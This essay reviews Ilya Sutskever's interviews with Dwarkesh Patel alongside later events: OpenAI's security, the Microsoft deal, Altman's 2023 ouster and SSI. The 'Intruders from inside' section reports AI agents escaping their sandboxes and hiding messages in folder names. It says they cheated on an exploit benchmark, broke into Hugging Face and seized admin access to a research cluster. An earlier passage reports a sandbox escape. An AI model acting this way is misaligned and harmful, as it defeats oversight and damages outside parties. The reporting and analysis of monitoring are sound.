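By his second interview with Patel, Sutskever was running SSI, which originally planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race", but he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He argued that the whole problem with AGI is its power, which even most people who work on AI cannot imagine until they see it. Showing people the system would persuade them far more than an essay about it. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. That works as long as people survive the failures and can still correct the system, which is least certain for the most powerful AI.

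Sutskever predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems began to feel powerful. OpenAI's behavior in 2026 fits this prediction. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test it, the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reported the compute overhead of the new monitoring, which is separate from the 2023 research pledge, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But Sutskever had expected every company to change, and Anthropic saw no need to pause.

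In 2023 Sutskever had talked about checking whether a model does what its developers want. In 2025 he also proposed that they should want an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to achieve than an AI that cares only about people, because he expected the AI to be sentient itself. He attributed people's having some empathy for animals to the brain using the same circuits to model others as it uses to model itself, and an AI might come to care about other beings in the same way. The argument depends on AI being sentient, which nobody knows how to establish, and he admitted that human empathy for animals may not be very strong.

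Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them. With one trillion AIs, today's eight billion people would be less than 1% of all sentient beings, and a system that gave every being equal weight might have little reason to put people first. This seemed the wrong criterion if the goal was for people to control the future. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best one, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to draw on. He added that a cap on the power of the strongest superintelligence would address many such worries, though he did not know how to impose one. He also feared that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the result, and suggested that perhaps developers should not build agents that pursue a reward in the usual way.

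His account of why alignment is hard had changed too. He now suspected that its difficulties were cases of unreliable generalization, which he also blamed for models' disappointing usefulness. A model's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them in new situations are both fragile. This would explain how a model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. But better generalization would also make a model more capable, and a model can understand perfectly what people value without caring about it.

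Sutskever found some hope in human beings, who care about their standing with others very reliably, even when they have serious mental disorders. This is evidence that a mind can hold complicated values dependably, but nobody yet knows how to reproduce it, and Sutskever could not explain how evolution had managed it. A gene can plausibly connect a pleasant smell to a reward, but the brain has to work out social standing from a great deal of information. He had considered whether evolution marks a fixed place in the brain as important, but rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

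### Life after AGI

In 2023 Patel asked Sutskever what he would do in an "AI retirement home". Sutskever thought that finding meaning would be hard, and that AI might help. He compared talking to an AGI with talking to the best meditation teacher in history, and hoped that people would see the world more correctly and become better for it. He also expected the world to change so much that many would struggle to understand it or contribute. He thought some would choose "to become part AI" to work on society's hardest problems. When Patel asked whether he would do so himself, Sutskever called it "very tempting".

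Sutskever would not describe the year 3000, and he disputed the idea that people get to decide what the world will look like. He hoped to avoid a government that asks an AGI how to run society and then follows its instructions. He preferred a world in which people make their own mistakes, suffer the consequences and gradually improve morally, while AGI provides "a base safety net". He did not say who would decide which mistakes were bad enough for AGI to intervene.

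Two years later he told Patel about a subtler way people could lose that freedom. Suppose everyone has an obedient AI that earns their money, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report. The person reads it and says, "Great, keep it up." Nobody has forced anything on them, but they no longer take part in their own affairs. His answer was to merge people with AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", a far more advanced version of the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, so that they would understand whatever their AI understood. In 2023 he had described merging as a choice some would find tempting, but now he presented it as the way to keep people involved in the long run. He said twice that he did not like this solution.

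In 2023 Sutskever objected to an AGI that governs society, rather than one that completes tasks for people. His 2025 example, an AI that earns a person's money and argues for their political views, is harder to classify. It only completes tasks, but if everyone had one, people would be left with little role in governing themselves.

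## Spies, Microsoft and agreement inside OpenAI

Patel also asked Sutskever about OpenAI as a company. Much more about it has come out since, some of it under oath.

### Spies and stolen secrets

Patel asked whether Sutskever worried about spies, or about foreign governments attacking OpenAI to get its weights. Sutskever said "you absolutely can't discount that" and expected it to be a problem for everyone building such systems. When Patel asked how OpenAI kept its weights from leaking, Sutskever credited "really good security people". Patel then asked how many people could log in to the machine that held the weights. Sutskever gave no number and said he was not worried about a leak.

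In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times revealed the breach in a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They also told the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the report, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

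The breach may have happened before or after Sutskever spoke to Patel, and nobody has said when he learned of it. It does not contradict what he said about the weights, but designs are worth stealing too. Sutskever said elsewhere in the interview that companies were publishing less, so rivals would take longer to rediscover a promising idea. A rival who could read the staff forum would avoid that delay, but would still need data, chips and skilled staff to turn a design into a model.

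After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the stated reason was a leak of other information, but the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

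Whether security is good enough depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research institute RAND, proposed five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for an easy target, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Sutskever did not say which of these attackers he had in mind. If the executives were right about the 2023 hacker, that person belonged near the bottom of the scale, though OpenAI presumably guarded its messages less closely than its weights.

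OpenAI later tightened its security. In 2024 Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined its board. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects, moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection, and installed fingerprint checks at some doors. Researchers learn less from their colleagues when such rules stop them from discussing their work.

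### Intruders from inside

In July 2026 the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, a threat that neither Patel nor Sutskever had raised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes with no internet access, but they could install software through a shared service. They discovered that they could leave files there for one another, and they got the service to send internet requests on their behalf. On 4 July their activity made the service stop working. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but the people in charge of the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, with messages encoded in folder names.

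Their task was ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

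They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover what they were doing. The company said the events did not affect customer data.

Most of what outsiders know about the compromise of OpenAI's cluster comes from OpenAI. METR (2026) sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

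Good security staff can keep strangers out and limit what each employee can reach, but an agent is already inside and needs computers and software to do its work. OpenAI had protections that might have stopped these agents, but it had not applied them to the test. It estimates that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation, and is further restricting access to weights. Patel had asked about alignment and security separately, but a misaligned agent with access to a company's computers is both an alignment and a security problem.

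### Microsoft

When Patel asked how training had gone on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, Sutskever said "Fantastic" and called Microsoft a very good partner. He was unlikely to criticise his company's largest investor in public, but he also had reason to be pleased. In 2017, after an OpenAI system beat an elite player at a video game, the founders concluded that further progress would require a very big computer. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

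Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on the same day about what each side got. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in the last, and built supercomputers for OpenAI. In return it got technical know-how and a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. The contracts called the licence exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology itself. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees at OpenAI and take part in major decisions affecting the technology's commercial use.

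Microsoft made money from the partnership through a share of OpenAI's profits, a return on its investment, and the fees OpenAI paid for Azure. The Azure fees made the investment less risky than it looked because they came back to Microsoft as revenue, although Microsoft still had to pay for the chips and electricity.

The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after it reached AGI. If an average undergraduate counts as an AGI, as Sutskever had told Patel, Microsoft might have lost its rights early, but a stricter definition could have let it keep them for decades. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would also cover models developed after AGI, up to 2032, and that an independent panel would have to verify any claim to have reached it. They also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft received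 about 27% of the new for-profit company, slightly more than the share held by the nonprofit that controls it. Nadella justified Microsoft's larger stake by citing the risk it had taken.

The partnership also gave Microsoft a great deal of influence when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nadella testified that he had no warning and that the board's handling of it was "amateur city". He tried to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft then offered jobs to the entire staff. People who leave an AI company usually lose access to its models and computers, but Microsoft had a licence to the technology and owned the cloud it ran on, so the hundreds of employees who threatened to move there could plausibly have continued much of their work. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, though he hardly needed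 to demand it, because the job offer made the employees' threat credible.

Sutskever told Patel that a disaster in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would keep anyone from getting more computing power for a few years. But he considered this only a setback, because factories elsewhere could make older designs. He also considered Google's TPU chips "almost the same thing" as the graphics chips that Nvidia sells. Both can do several hundred calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so both have to process many inputs together. He concluded that only cost mattered, though he admitted he did not know what TPUs cost. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes both kinds of chip, so Google's chips offer little protection against a disaster in Taiwan.

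### "Eye to eye"

Patel asked Sutskever what he believed that even most people at OpenAI would find far-fetched. Sutskever gave no example, saying that his colleagues had a good sense of what he thought and that they had reached the point where "we see eye to eye on all these questions".

*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of the sworn evidence Sutskever gave in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. He said that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he confirmed this in court in May 2026. He was therefore already considering it when he spoke to Patel. His answer to Patel could still have been true, because the question was about ideas, not whether he trusted Altman, and he could hardly have raised such doubts on a podcast. But agreement about the future of AI is little evidence that a company's leaders trust one another.

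Sutskever would not say he had been planning Altman's removal for a year, because it had not been feasible. He had been waiting for most directors to be "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. The independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then discussed Altman with him and asked for evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting it.

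The resulting 52-page document began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the document as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to end the discussions.

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the other people involved. "It didn't occur to me," he said. One section concerned a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in the deposition that he had not really known whether Altman supported the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also gave a firsthand example, saying that Altman had told him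 and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Toner described the case against Altman in similar terms. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her saying that the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than any single thing. Her testimony supports Sutskever's but is not fully independent of it, because the process began, she said, when he confided in her, and the board relied partly on his document.

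On 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". Hundreds of them soon said they would leave. He had told Patel eight months earlier that people at OpenAI knew his views, but he badly misjudged their opinion of Altman. In the deposition he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

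That weekend the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying it would be consistent with its mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think they applied.

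On Monday 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever deeply regretted his part and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Later that week he voted to bring Altman back. He said in court that he did so because he had not wanted the company to be destroyed. His reversal did not mean that he had changed his mind about Altman's conduct.

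Altman testified the next day that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and had not tried to deceive the board. He spoke of misunderstandings, criticised how the directors handled his removal, and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

The verdict did not settle who was right. Musk was suing over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, not over the dismissal. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations. Musk said he would appeal.

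Sutskever had financial reasons to help OpenAI. He put the value of his stake at about $7 billion, and he had said in the deposition that the company was probably paying his lawyers. He helped OpenAI by testifying that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit. But his testimony about Altman could only hurt the company, so his finances do not explain it.

### Safe Superintelligence

When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders. Fortune (2024) quotes the post but also reports that Hinton, his former doctoral supervisor, said Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and Altman had not. A public farewell is weak evidence of what someone thinks, particularly if they still have a valuable stake in the company. But Hinton was judging from outside OpenAI.

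In the deposition, Sutskever said he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He said SSI's purpose was to do a new and different kind of research, but did not explain the idea behind it. Investors have backed SSI anyway, and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports a valuation of $32 billion.

In his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion. Its largest rivals had far more, but he argued that they used much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gap in what each could devote to research was smaller. SSI had not yet released a model, so it had no customers to serve, and nobody outside the company could test his idea.
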